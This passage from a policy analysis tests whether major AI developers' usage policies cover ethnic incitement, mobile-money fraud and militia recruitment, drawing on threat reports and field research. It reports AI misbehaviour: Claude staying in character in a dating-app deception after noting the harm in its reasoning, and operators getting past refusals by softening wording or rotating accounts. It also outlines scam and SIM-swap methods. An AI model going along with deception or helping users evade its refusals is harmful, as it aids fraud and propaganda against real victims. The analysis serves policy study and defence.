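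This was partisan deception rather than ethnic incitement. Anthropic describes posts about electricity prices and coalition politics, and reports no slurs, threats or claims about the Luo or Kikuyu communities. Some Kenyans might still have read an ethnic message into the posts, because they cast Wandayi, who is Luo, as the hero and Gachagua and Kenyatta, who are both Kikuyu, as the villains.

Other AI content in Kenyan politics has also been mostly partisan. Eastleigh Voice's *How artificial intelligence deepfakes, disinformation could shape Kenya's 2027 elections* describes an AI-generated video in which the interior minister appears to call himself a failure and resign. *AI, Hashtags and Deepfakes* (Ngunjiri, 2025) reports that Baraza Media Lab, a Kenyan media organisation, found repeated fake videos of the CNN presenter Fareed Zakaria and AI-made content meant to keep people away from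 protests. The lab's analysis also covers the ethnic "41 vs 1" narrative, which sets Kenya's other communities against the Kikuyu, but doesn't connect it with AI. Africa Check's *Altered Video Falsely Claims Residents of Kenya's Kisii County Asked President Ruto* (2026) describes a video of a crowd telling Ruto to resign as altered, which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone used generative AI.

### Nigeria, Ethiopia and Mali

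Nigeria votes in early 2027, and Premium Times' *AI-driven disinformation major threat to 2027 general election* (2026) reports that the head of the country's electoral commission has called AI-driven disinformation a major threat to the election. In allAfrica's *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026), a Deutsche Welle report, an editor at the fact-checking organisation Dubawa describes parties that exaggerate the size of their crowds. The preliminary voters' register also contained pictures that appeared to be AI-generated. Nigeria is divided by both ethnicity and religion, but these documented examples concern neither. The report doesn't identify a tool in either case.

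In one Nigerian example, a lawmaker made inflammatory remarks at a rally and then claimed that the clips had been manipulated with AI. Akintunde Babatunde, who runs a journalism centre in Abuja, thinks the deeper danger is that people may dismiss genuine evidence because they know that convincing fakes exist. No usage policy could have stopped the lawmaker, since he didn't need a model to make his remarks or to deny them.

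Schroeder and colleagues chose Ethiopia and Mali as case studies of how AI could affect politics in countries at war. During the 2020–2022 war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, the government and its supporters ran a Twitter campaign portraying the party that ruled Tigray as a threat to the nation's existence. Ethiopians at home and abroad joined in, and people on both sides came to use hashtags to spread ethnic hatred. The government has since organised what researchers call a "media army" of paid activists and influencers.

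More recently, AI-generated images, video, voices and music have promoted Ethiopia's demand for access to the Red Sea. They circulated on X and TikTok, and former officials and pro-government accounts shared some of them. This is nationalist propaganda for a foreign-policy goal, with no clear connection to an election or to hatred between Ethiopians. Schroeder and colleagues warn that an AI-assisted campaign could tell the same story differently in Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya, but they don't claim that anyone has done this.

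The study documents no AI operation in Mali, so it provides no evidence of AI-made incitement there. It includes the country because such an operation would be especially likely to do harm. The army, Tuareg-led movements, jihadists and foreign governments already compete online over who is winning the war and who has betrayed the country, and few people can check their claims. In one survey of Malian journalists and media professionals, about 68% reported concerns about censorship or censored themselves. The only Malian case in Anthropic's overview of its September findings concerns surveillance. A consultant to the security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting phone communications.

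Models' weak command of local languages may have delayed such campaigns. A model that writes stilted Bambara, Mali's main language, is of limited use to a propagandist. But the same weakness hampers filters and fact-checkers, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that a propagandist can get around it by hiring a local speaker or writing in French. They expect people to choose the message and models to multiply it, which is how the Kenyan operation worked.

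### Malaysia and Bangladesh

Anthropic's report comes closest to ethnic politics in a case from Malaysia, where the largest parties have long appealed to Malay, Chinese or Indian voters. According to Anthropic, an Istanbul technology company used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform and sold access to it. The platform used census data and millions of voter records to target divisions over "race, religion, and royalty" in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It also ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and a false news site, and produced fabricated dossiers about an opposition politician and civil-society groups.

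Claude refused several requests and once identified a dossier as political defamation, but the operators softened the wording and continued. Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two, meaning it appeared on several platforms but didn't spread into real communities. The constituency profiles show that someone intended to exploit ethnic and religious divisions. But Anthropic doesn't quote any message that attacks an ethnic group, and the material it describes in detail is fake engagement and defamation.

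In Bangladesh, one man used 29 Claude accounts in rotation to mass-produce false news in Bengali supporting the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising. He generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 longer stories for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. He aimed them at rural supporters with limited literacy, for whom video may be the main source of news, so using video added to the risk. The stories accused rival parties of working for foreign powers and of wanting to govern like the Taliban. The Taliban accusation plays on religious fears, but it targeted parties and protest leaders, not a religious community. Anthropic put the operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence of a wider audience.

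The published cases include a good deal of AI-made deception around elections, some of it in places with a history of communal violence. They include no clear instance of AI-made ethnic incitement and no violence that anyone has traced to an AI-made post. Inciters may rarely use AI, since they can spread rumours without it, or investigators may have missed the cases where they do. Anthropic can investigate only its own models and says it publishes its most notable cases rather than typical ones. Fact-checkers can often show that a picture is false without finding out how someone made it. If someone makes a post with an open-weight model and sends it to a WhatsApp group, neither a developer nor a fact-checker may ever see it.

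### What the clauses reach

The four policies differ more as the content becomes less explicit. The table applies their wording to five kinds of message.

| Message | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call to attack an ethnic group | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Coded insult without a call to violence | Doubtful; the Model Spec restricts the model | Implied, as hateful behaviour | Implied, as hate speech | Implied, as harassment of a group |
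| Rumour of an attack that the user knows to be false | Implied, as deceit | Implied, as incitement | Implied, as incitement | Implied, as incitement or disinformation |
| True but inflammatory claim | Doubtful | Implied only if it promotes hatred or violence | Implied only if it is hate speech or incitement | Implied only if the user means to incite |
| Openly signed partisan messages at scale | Named | Allowed unless hateful | Allowed unless hateful | Allowed unless meant to incite |

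Some incitement is explicit. Kipruto reported that in Kitui County, where Kamba farmers and Somali herders have clashed over water and grazing, some accounts urged the farmers to poison crops and water sources. Asking an AI to write such a post would break every policy, and a reviewer could see why without knowing anything about Kitui.

A reviewer does need to know the word when an insult is coded, but the history of "tugeges" shows that knowing the word isn't enough. A developer's filter that blocked it in 2025 would have stopped some attacks on Kikuyus, along with many ordinary jokes about politicians. It would also have hindered moderators and researchers asking what the word meant.

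Anthropic and Google have rules about false election information, but a false rumour that the neighbours are sharpening machetes isn't about candidates, polling stations or results. A reviewer would have to treat it as incitement, even though it reads only as a call to self-defence. The rules on deceit apply only when the user knows the rumour is false, so they don't cover a frightened mother who believes the rumour and asks a chatbot to translate it for her relatives. Such a warning may also be true, in which case refusing to translate it could lead to deaths, and the model usually can't check whether it is before answering.

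A true claim can be just as dangerous. On the eve of a vote, for example, someone could send thousands of people an accurate account of a murder by a man from a rival community, with his ethnicity in the first line. Rules against deception wouldn't apply, because nothing in it is false. A rule against promoting hatred might, but a newspaper would report the same murder, perhaps with the same facts. The message and the news report differ in purpose and timing, which Benesch's framework takes into account but a request to a chatbot may not reveal.

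Kenyan law goes further than the policies here. Section 62 of the National Cohesion and Integration Act makes it a crime to utter words intended to stir up hatred, contempt or hostility on the basis of ethnicity or race, according to allAfrica's *Digital Posts Carry Same Legal Consequences As Public Speeches* (2026). In the commission's summary, the offence depends on intent, not on whether the words are false, so the developers' bans on illegal use could apply even to a true message in Kenya.

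But a developer that relied on Section 62 would depend on how the authorities apply it. allAfrica's *NCIC-Led Alliance Launches Coordinated Crackdown On Hate Speech Ahead of 2027 Polls* (2026) reported that Kenyan agencies announced a joint crackdown on hate speech in August 2026, hours after the arrest of an MP whose filmed remarks had targeted Ruto's supporters. The government has also moved to regulate AI content that its critics use. Wasike's *Why Kenya is cracking down on viral AI-generated content* (2025) describes how such content helped fuel dissent. A rule that prohibited all inflammatory statements, including true ones, would help a government hide damaging facts.

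If Wandayi's own staff had asked for the same 50 posts and published them openly under his name, they would have broken OpenAI's limits on campaigning at scale but not Anthropic's rules. OpenAI's rule incidentally prohibits some ethnic appeals, along with many harmless messages about electricity prices. An appeal to vote for "one of our own" is ordinary politics in much of the world, and a developer could hardly ban it as hate. It becomes more dangerous when the speaker adds that anyone from the group who votes otherwise is a traitor. This accusation is one of the hallmarks in the guide to dangerous speech, but a speaker can make it without criticizing the other group.

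A defender of the present policies can argue that broad clauses on hatred and deception already cover most of this, and the Kenyan operation is good evidence for that. Anthropic's ban on covert campaigns was enough to act on, without a clause mentioning Kenya, the Luo or the Kikuyu. The same ban covers the fake accounts in Malaysia and would probably cover a covert campaign of ethnic incitement. A reviewer can often spot 50 nearly identical posts without understanding their coded words, and the ban will still apply when the next campaign uses different coded words.

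The reply is weaker for people who have no reason to hide who they are. In Benesch's framework, speech is more dangerous when the speaker is popular or influential with the audience, so a well-known politician or preacher usually gains by using his own name. Suppose a county governor asks for a speech that mocks his rival's voters as "tugeges". He deceives nobody, so a reviewer at Anthropic or Google would have to decide whether the word is hateful, and Meta, the Oversight Board and Kenya's own commission disagreed about that.

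## Do the policies cover mobile-money fraud?

All four developers ban fraud and scams, and nobody defends stealing from a phone account, so disputes over wording matter much less here than they do for incitement. But a thief often needs only a short, polite message, identical to ones honest people send every day.

### An account with a phone number

Mobile money took off after 2007, when the Kenyan phone operator Safaricom launched M-PESA. As Thales' *From access to engagement* explains, a customer gives cash to an agent, who credits her account. She can send money to another user by text message or through a simple phone menu, and the recipient can collect it as cash from another agent. The recipient's phone number is the account number, and the sender authorises the payment with a PIN.

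Storchi (2026), in *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026*, counted 593 million mobile-money accounts in monthly use in 2025, 341 million of them in Sub-Saharan Africa. More than $2 trillion passed through mobile money that year. In 2024, it was the only formal financial account that almost 190 million adults had. Storchi wrote the report for the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators.

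Much of what makes mobile money convenient also helps thieves. *Mobile money fraud typologies and mitigation strategies* (Wambugu, 2024), another GSMA study, reports that operators issue phone numbers in sequence, so a thief can guess a working account number. Most transfers are instant and skip the clearing process that delays many bank payments, which lets a thief collect the cash from an agent before the victim notices. Many customers have little money and read with difficulty, and an interviewee in Pakistan said that some hand their phones to agents to carry out transactions. The sums are usually small compared with bank fraud, so the police may not take a case seriously even when the victim has lost a good part of her savings.

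### How the frauds work

In a false "wrong transfer", a stranger convinces the victim that he sent her money by mistake and asks for it back. She then "returns" money she never received. Synaptique, a software vendor, describes this scam in a blog post. It works partly because real wrong transfers are so common, since anyone who mistypes one digit may send a week's wages to a stranger.

Other thieves want the victim's PIN or personal details. They may pretend to work for the phone operator, or announce a prize and ask for a fee to release it. The Telecoms Chamber, an industry body, warns of fake agents who ask for personal information to "update" a customer's SIM registration. With enough information, a thief can persuade the operator to move the victim's number to a new SIM card, which is called a SIM swap. The swap can give him control of her mobile-money account. It can also help him rob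 her bank account, because when the bank calls to check a suspicious transfer, he answers and confirms it.

Some thieves don't need to deceive customers. Wambugu describes a scheme in which employees of a provider and its software supplier create electronic money with no cash behind it, send it to fictitious customers and withdraw it through complicit agents.

In Wambugu's survey of industry workers, about 90% said identity fraud was prevalent. The figures were 88% for social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or information), 87% for insider fraud and 79% for SIM swaps. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 52 people, and they don't measure how often each fraud occurs or how much it costs. Storchi's 2026 report relies on the same survey, so newer figures may not exist.

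India's UPI and Brazil's Pix also move money instantly and let people pay to a phone number, but they mostly connect bank accounts and don't depend on cash agents. Storchi reports that Pix carried $4.5 trillion in 2024 and that UPI passed 20 billion transactions in August 2025. False refund claims and impersonation work there in much the same way, since a deceived customer authorises the payment herself. But the bodies that run these systems can change the rules for a whole country. Brazil's central bank set up a procedure for returning money after a fraud. In October 2025 India's payments corporation stopped individuals from sending each other payment requests through UPI. Thieves had used these requests to make victims approve a payment when they thought they were receiving one.

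### What the loss figures measure

In a survey used for INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), 97% of the 36 African countries that responded reported mobile-money fraud, making it the most widespread type of scam. INTERPOL counts about 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards in Kenya in 2025 and $3.8 million stolen from mobile wallets there. People in Ghana lost $1.3 million in the first quarter of the year.

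Some of INTERPOL's larger figures are less reliable. It writes that SIM-swap fraud in Kenya rose by 327%, but it cites a headline about a 327% rise in Safaricom's *investigations* of such fraud. Investigations can rise without any increase in fraud if an operator looks harder.

INTERPOL also puts reported cybercrime losses in Africa at $484 million in 2025, with 87,000 victims. These figures nearly match the totals for one police campaign, Operation Serengeti 2.0, which ran from June to August 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Interpol-Led African Cybercrime Crackdown Leads to 1209 Arrests* gives 87,858 victims and losses of $484,965,199 for that operation. The annual total therefore probably measures only what the operation uncovered. INTERPOL attributes about $300 million of those losses to one network in Zambia. INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks,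 recover millions* (2025) lists the operation's targets as ransomware, online scams and business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a company's managers or suppliers. It is unclear how much of the money, if any, came from mobile-money accounts.

INTERPOL estimates that cybercrime of all kinds cost Africa at least $5 billion in 2025, but there seems to be no reliable total for mobile-money fraud alone.

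### What AI has to do with it

Africanews (2026) reported that, according to INTERPOL, 55% of recorded cybercrime cases in Africa involve AI, counting everything from ransomware to sexual blackmail. INTERPOL also writes that many national police units lack the technical capability to respond to incidents involving AI-generated content. Such units can hardly tell which messages a model wrote, so the 55% is probably based more on impressions than on an actual count.

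Some uses of AI are better documented. INTERPOL describes criminals who combine real personal data with invented details into synthetic identities, which they use to register SIM cards and take out mobile loans. Others make deepfake videos of national leaders to advertise fake trading platforms. Blackmailers fabricate sexual images from photos on social media, and often collect payment through mobile money. INTERPOL says that losses among victims aged 18 to 24 in Ghana rose fivefold in 2025, largely because of such images. Of these schemes, only the synthetic-identity fraud targets the mobile-money system itself.

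There is much less evidence on false refund claims and stolen PINs. INTERPOL writes in general terms about scam operations that use personalised lures and cloned voices. GSMA's *Fraud and scams safety report* (2025) warns that AI lets organised criminals deceive people on a large scale, and calls mobile-money users a key target in Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America. Neither passage describes anyone using a model to empty a mobile-money account. INTERPOL also doesn't mention AI in its figures on SIM cards and wallets in Kenya and Ghana.

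A mobile-money thief could clone the voice of a victim's son, or a foreign gang could use a model to write natural Kiswahili. These are reasonable fears, and both kinds of theft may already be happening, but neither has been documented yet.

The same is true of scam centres, where organised gangs run large-scale frauds and sometimes force captives to do the work. In INTERPOL's survey, 72% of countries reported at least a slight presence of such centres. A gang with captive workers has less need for a model to write its messages, but it may still want one to translate them so that the workers can deceive people in languages they don't speak.

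### A ban that is hard to apply

None of the four policies mentions mobile money, but their general bans on fraud cover these thefts by implication. A reviewer who knows that someone is running a false refund scheme has grounds to act under any of the four.

A clause naming M-PESA would therefore add little to the rules, though it might lead someone to write a test. Testers don't need one to start, since an international network of government institutes has already tested models on fraud in Kiswahili.

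The reviewer may struggle to tell that a request is fraudulent, because honest people might ask a chatbot for nearly the same text as a thief would. The table lists some of these people.

| Fraud | Who else might ask for the text | What would tell them apart | Who can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| False "wrong transfer" | Someone who mistyped a phone number | Whether the transfer took place | The phone operator |
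| Fake message from an operator | The operator's own customer-service staff | Who is sending the message | The phone operator |
| Fee to release a false prize | A shop with a real promotion | Whether the prize exists | The company named in the message |
| Advertisement for someone to pass on stolen money | An employer looking for a payments clerk | Where the money comes from | Banks and phone operators |

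The last row matters because thieves need other people's accounts to move what they steal. INTERPOL reports that criminals recruit account holders through fake advertisements for jobs such as "financial agent". It cites a survey of people in Africa who had encountered fraud. Almost 77% had heard of passing on illicit money in this way, but only 12% understood the legal consequences. A model that writes such an advertisement may help a criminal recruit someone who believes the job is legitimate.

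A case from the United States shows how badly a model can do when every message looks ordinary. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to play fake users on more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep chatting. The studio hired people for the video calls. Its instructions to Claude resembled those for a normal role-play or companion app, and Anthropic says the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange".

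In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character anyway, so recognizing the harm would not have been enough on its own.

Stricter filters would also hinder people who fight fraud. GSMA (2026) reports that 96% of the providers in its fraud study run awareness programmes. Someone writing a warning for such a programme may well ask a model for an example of a scam message, and a filter that checks only the text could block that request while allowing a thief's politer one.

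### Twenty thieves among ten thousand users

If fraud is rare, even a good classifier will flag more honest people than thieves. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests for a polite message asking someone to return a mistaken transfer, and 20 of them come from thieves. A classifier that catches 90% of the thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 18 thieves and about 100 honest people.

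It will flag 18 thieves and about 100 of the 9,980 honest users. The share of flagged users who are thieves is therefore

18 / (18 + 100) ≈ 15%.

If the developer closed every flagged account, it would punish more than five honest people for each thief. To make even half the flags correct, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.18%.

The example also makes the classifier's job look easier than it is. If a thief and a shopkeeper type the same sentence, no program that reads only that sentence can tell them apart. Refusing the request wouldn't achieve much, because writing the message themselves would be only a small nuisance for either of them. And if the model helps the thief once, he can send the same message to a thousand people without returning to the chatbot.

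The model could write the message and add that the recipient should check her balance before sending anything. This advice would not inconvenience an honest user, but it would help only against a thief careless enough to leave it in.

Information about accounts makes a much bigger difference. Suppose someone could also check whether strangers had recently complained about the phone number that is to receive the "refund". Say the check finds complaints for 80% of the thieves and 1% of the honest users, regardless of what the classifier decided. Keeping only the flags with complaints would leave about 14 thieves and one honest user. More than 90% of the remaining flags would be correct, but six of the original 20 thieves would escape instead of two.

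An AI developer usually can't make this check because it may not know the phone number and has no record of complaints to the operator. The operator has both, along with the account's history and the date of the last SIM change. For a false refund claim, it has even better evidence, a record of whether the first transfer took place. With that record, the operator has little need to consider the message's tone.

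Developers can see some signs of fraud at the account level, such as one customer asking for refund messages in 300 different names, or a group of new accounts sharing the same infrastructure. OpenAI relies on this kind of monitoring because scams are hard to identify from the text alone. It should work best against someone who runs a service for other scammers, such as the 2025 Telegram bot for writing dating messages that Anthropic mentions, but it will seldom catch a scammer who uses one phone and one saved message.

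### Is this a payments problem?

One could conclude that usage policies are irrelevant to mobile-money fraud. People stole mobile money long before chatbots could write a convincing text message, and they can still do so without AI. A corrupt employee does not need a model to create fictitious accounts, and the operator is the one who can stop him. On this view, the money spent on training a classifier to recognize M-PESA fraud would do more good at Safaricom.

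Operators have started to use AI this way. Storchi describes how M-PESA flags transactions that are unusual for a customer, and how Airtel Money in Rwanda trains its system on past frauds. Anthropic's policy bans tracking people but exempts fraud detection on an account whose holder has agreed to it.

But operators often make poor use of what they have. In Wambugu's survey, 94% of respondents had a fraud-management system, yet 55% had concerns about its effectiveness and only about 10% used advanced technology such as AI. The survey also found that 96% of providers detected fraud through customer complaints, which often come after the money has gone. About 71% of respondents considered law enforcement ineffective, though this finding deserves some caution because they work in the industry. Commsrisk's *Mobile Money Providers Have Low Opinion of Effectiveness of Law Enforcement* accuses the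 GSMA's annual report of overlooking who needs to do more to reduce fraud.

Better payment controls also have limits. A deceived customer enters the correct PIN on her own phone, so the transfer may look normal to the operator. Making transfers easier to reverse would help customers deceived by false refund claims, but it would also help dishonest buyers. Wambugu describes buyers who pay a merchant, take the goods and then have the payment reversed, which may leave the merchant without the stock or the money.

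Stricter SIM registration has also had mixed results. INTERPOL reports that attempted fraud in Tanzania fell by 19% after the authorities tightened enforcement, although the newspaper headline it cites credits better awareness and reporting. Nigeria reduced fraud in 2024 by linking SIM cards to national identity numbers. According to INTERPOL, criminals adapted quickly, and in 2025 the hotspots moved to Cameroon, Mali and Tanzania itself, where criminals exploited weak identity checks.

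The payments view is mostly right about the polite refund message, where the operator has the decisive facts and the AI developer has almost none. It is less convincing about identity fraud. As operators check their customers more carefully, thieves have more reason to ask a model for a false face or a forged identity card. Developers' bans on fraud and forgery are more likely to work against these requests, because far fewer honest people ask for a forged identity card than for help with a mistaken transfer.

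## Do the policies cover recruitment by militias?

All four developers ban help with terrorism and violence, but none of their policies mentions recruitment by armed groups. How far the general bans apply depends partly on who is recruiting, and in most wars people disagree about what to call the recruiters.

### Militias, insurgents and terrorists

A militia is an armed group outside the regular army, usually raised from one community, region or party. An insurgent group fights to overthrow a government or break away from it, while a state-aligned armed group fights on the government's side without being fully under its command. A designated terrorist group is any group that a government or the United Nations has put on a terrorist list, which often makes it a crime to give the group money or other help.

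A group can change category without changing much else. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) began as a local militia that the state employed against rebels, according to Small Wars Journal's *Violent Non-State Actors and Generative AI in Warfare* (2026). The RSF has been at war with the Sudanese army since April 2023. In Yemen, the Houthis were a "technologically unremarkable militia" when they seized the capital in 2014, according to The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*. By 2023 they ruled 20 to 24 million people, according to a US government estimate cited in *Assessing the Houthi War Effort Since October 2023*.

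Designation depends on politics as well as on what a group does. The United States listed the Houthis as a foreign terrorist organisation in January 2021. President Biden removed them in his first month in office, and President Trump put them back in 2025, according to a memo by the House Republican Policy Committee. The Houthis had hardly changed in the few weeks between the first listing and the removal. Governments also seldom list the militias that fight for them.

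Allies can belong to different categories too. In Mali, JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, allied in 2025 with the FLA, a mainly Tuareg movement that wants independence for the north, and the two attacked the army together in April 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that Mali's insurgents hold a mix of Islamist, ethnic and nationalist views, and that some used to serve in the army they are fighting. bicc's *Maximising Impact of Defection Programming in the Lake Chad Basin* (2025) accurately calls Boko Haram's factions, which the UN Security Council has listed, "armed groups designated as terrorist organisations".

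### Why people join

Propaganda is often a minor reason people join armed groups. Boko Haram operates around Lake Chad, where Nigeria, Niger, Chad and Cameroon meet. Extreme poverty, missing public services and abuses by the security forces keep supplying it with recruits, according to the 2026 Global Terrorism Index, as summarised in Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*. A small wage can attract someone with no income. A man whose brother was killed by soldiers may want revenge, and a family that the police can't protect may turn to an armed group that can.

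Trust Radio's *Boko Haram’s resurgence deepens security crisis in Nigeria, Chad, others* reports that former fighters are rejoining JAS, one of Boko Haram's two main factions, because reintegration programmes left them without prospects. The other faction, ISWAP, executes members who desert. It also gives commanders from Cameroon a share of power, partly because they can recruit in their home areas, according to ISS, an African security research institute. Commanders have little need for a chatbot when they recruit relatives.

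Other groups appeal to ethnic loyalty or political anger. In Darfur, in western Sudan, the RSF has drawn many of its fighters from Arab tribes, and some tribal leaders have publicly declared their support. JNIM adapts much of its propaganda to national grievances, according to the Washington Examiner's *How al Qaeda repositioned itself to dominate the central Sahel*. GIFCT (2026), the technology industry's counter-terrorism forum, reports that in Afghanistan, groups affiliated with Islamic State and the Pakistani Taliban post content online partly to attract recruits and money.

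Some people are tricked into joining armed groups by false job offers. Mexican cartels have advertised jobs as security guards and then held the applicants in training camps. Men from India, Nepal and Kenya have accepted what they thought were civilian jobs in Russia and ended up fighting in Ukraine. Russia's army is not a militia, but a militia could use the same kind of offer.

Armed groups recruit children by all these methods. Boko Haram has abducted them, and groups in Colombia have attracted teenagers with videos of money and motorcycles. A child may also follow an older brother, or go where there is food. Under international law, a child's consent does not excuse recruitment. An optional protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child says that armed groups other than a state's own forces should never recruit anyone under 18.

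### What armed groups do with AI

The best evidence that an armed group uses AI concerns weapons and attacks, not recruitment. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. They described commanders using ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and other chatbots for help with weapons and with planning and reviewing attacks, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Both Boko Haram factions had set up special units for this, and foreign jihadists had come to train selected commanders.

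The study doesn't measure how much the chatbots helped, and former fighters may misremember or exaggerate. Still, it contradicts what most experts had believed. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) explains that they thought such groups used AI mainly for propaganda, disinformation and recruitment material. They were relying on traces left in forums and Telegram groups, where propaganda is easier to find than battle plans. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, had described African terrorist groups' use of AI as having "little sophistication".

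HSToday does not list recruitment among the uses it reports from the interviews. Lower-ranking fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots and had to pass their questions up to commanders, so a fighter recruiting his neighbours probably had no access.

The evidence from Mali concerns propaganda. The Timbuktu Institute, a research centre in Dakar, studied how each side in the war uses generative AI, and Sud Quotidien's *In Mali, generative AI joins the information war* summarises its findings. JNIM has used AI for little more than posters advertising its videos. Supporters of the FLA created Azzghim, an AI-generated Tuareg fighter who denounces Mali's Russian allies on TikTok. One account that reposts him has 207,000 followers. Another account features an AI-generated teenage boy. The institute suggests that such a character can reach young people more easily, which would make him useful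 for recruitment, but the summary does not describe him asking anyone to enlist.

The government's side does the same on a larger scale. A TikTok account run from Bamako, the capital, has more than 436,000 followers and publishes AI-made videos celebrating the army and Russia's Africa Corps. In an interview republished by allAfrica, the institute's director, Bakary Sambe, called the jihadists' use "fairly rudimentary" compared with "a genuine professional machine on the Russian side".

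The closest thing to evidence that AI changed people's allegiance comes from Sudan. In October 2023 a TikTok channel associated with the RSF released fake recordings of the former president, Omar al-Bashir, criticising the head of the army. Small Wars Journal writes that this led some of al-Bashir's supporters to stop supporting the army. It doesn't explain how anyone established this, or say whether any of them fought for the RSF. Later, a group that supports the army circulated AI-made videos of tribal leaders in Darfur backing the RSF. A fake endorsement could bring in recruits where men follow their elders into war, but these videos came from the RSF's enemies and inflamed ethnic tensions.

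The most direct evidence of AI use in recruitment concerns Islamic State. According to Small Wars Journal, its affiliates spread AI-made videos to attract recruits after the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024. Sud Quotidien says Islamic State already uses personalised recruitment chatbots, but gives no example. The Timbuktu Institute says only that JNIM might use such chatbots.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that armed groups make propaganda with AI, some of it meant to attract recruits, but none of these accounts identifies a person who joined because of it. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* cautions that worst-case speculation often shapes claims in this field, and expects AI's effects to build gradually. That seems right for recruitment, although a private conversation between a recruiter and a teenager would leave few traces for researchers.

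### The missile builders in Yemen

One case in Anthropic's September 2026 report probably involves an armed group. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles, and one of its programmes had a target range of more than 2,000 km. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts.

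The company doesn't say whom the cell worked for. The Houthis control north-western Yemen and have spent a decade acquiring longer-range weapons, so a ballistic-missile programme there is probably theirs. The case did not involve recruitment.

The Houthi case does show the advantage of a rule that applies to everyone. Anthropic prohibits all users from developing weapons, so it could close the accounts without deciding whether the Houthis were a government, a militia or a terrorist organisation. Anthropic has no equivalent rule for recruitment.

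### Five recruiters and four policies

Microsoft's policy comes closest to naming militia recruitment. The April 2025 version of its code of conduct for business customers prohibits content that "aids in recruitment to a terrorist organization". The code also applies to OpenAI's models when customers use them through Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI's own Model Spec includes the example of a request for a pamphlet to convince young people to join ISIS. Under the Spec, the model should refuse, but may offer to explain how such pamphlets work or suggest ways to counter them. Neither text addresses recruitment by a group that nobody has called terrorist or extremist.

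Suppose five recruiters each ask a chatbot for an advertisement that doesn't mention violence. The table shows which rules a reviewer could apply after learning who was asking.

| Recruiter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designated terrorist group | Implied, as terrorism | Implied, as terrorism | Implied, as terrorism | Implied, as terrorism |
| Undesignated militia that attacks civilians | Implied, as violence | Implied, as violence | Implied, as violence | Implied, as violence |
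| Village self-defence group | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Implied, as a military use |
| Pro-government militia | Implied, as national security use without approval | Doubtful; a government contract may permit it | Doubtful | Implied, as a military use |
| Employer whose "warehouse job" is at the front | Implied, as deceit | Implied, as fraud or trafficking | Implied, as fraud | Implied, as fraud or trafficking |

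Recruitment by a militia that attacks civilians is easy to judge only if the reviewer has heard of the group. Its leaflet may promise food, a monthly wage and the respect of the village. A model that doesn't recognise the name could misclassify the group as a youth association. This is the same problem as coded speech, except that the group's name may be the only coded word.

A self-defence group is hard to judge, even for a reviewer who knows all about it. In north-eastern Nigeria, civilians formed patrols to protect their neighbourhoods from Boko Haram, and these grew into the Civilian Joint Task Force. The force helped the army drive Boko Haram out of the city of Maiduguri, but it also used children, and in 2017 it signed an agreement with the United Nations to stop. A chatbot that refused to write a recruitment notice for the first patrols would have failed people with good reason to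 be afraid, but one that wrote notices for the force a few years later might have helped it recruit children.

It can be hard to tell whether a pro-government militia is part of the state's forces. In eastern Congo, militias known as Wazalendo, Swahili for "patriots", fight alongside the army against the M23 rebels. OpenAI requires approval for national security uses, so a Wazalendo commander who used ChatGPT to recruit fighters without approval would break the rules. The rule less clearly applies to a sympathiser who uses ChatGPT to write a song urging young men to join. Read literally, Anthropic's ban on promoting "any act of violence" could rule out recruitment posters for any army. The company probably doesn't intend that, but a reviewer who allows posters for a national army must then decide whether the Wazalendo count as part of one.

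Meta's ban on military uses makes that decision unnecessary, as does Mistral's *Usage Policy* (2025). Mistral, a French developer, prohibits content related to "military and warfare", whichever side the user is on. The drawback is over-refusal, because a literal reading would also prohibit a school essay about the Battle of Adwa. Mistral's policy doesn't apply to its open-weight models, which would be more convenient for a militia that wanted to avoid attention.

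The false job offer is the best covered of the five, at least on paper. Besides the general bans on fraud, Anthropic prohibits exploiting people because of their "social or economic situation", which would include a jobless man's in Nairobi. Microsoft's ban on trafficking explicitly includes recruiting people for forced labour. But an honest employer needs the same text, as with the polite refund message, so the text alone doesn't show whether the offer is false.

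Rules on children can also apply without anyone classifying the group. Anthropic bans "any other form of exploitation of a minor", and OpenAI forbids using its tools to endanger anyone under 18. A recruiter who asks for something that will appeal to 15-year-olds breaks both rules, even if his cause is just, but he can hide this by leaving out the age.

The user may also be the person being recruited. Under the Model Spec, a model should discourage users who seem vulnerable to radicalisation, without lecturing them. The sample reply to someone thinking of joining ISIS relies mainly on the group's terrorist designation and the legal risk. That answer would not help a boy in eastern Congo who says that the local militia is the only thing protecting his family. The militia may not be designated as a terrorist group, and he may be right about the protection. The model could still tell him about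 the risks and suggest people who help children leave armed groups, but it would need some local knowledge to do so.

### Are the general bans enough?

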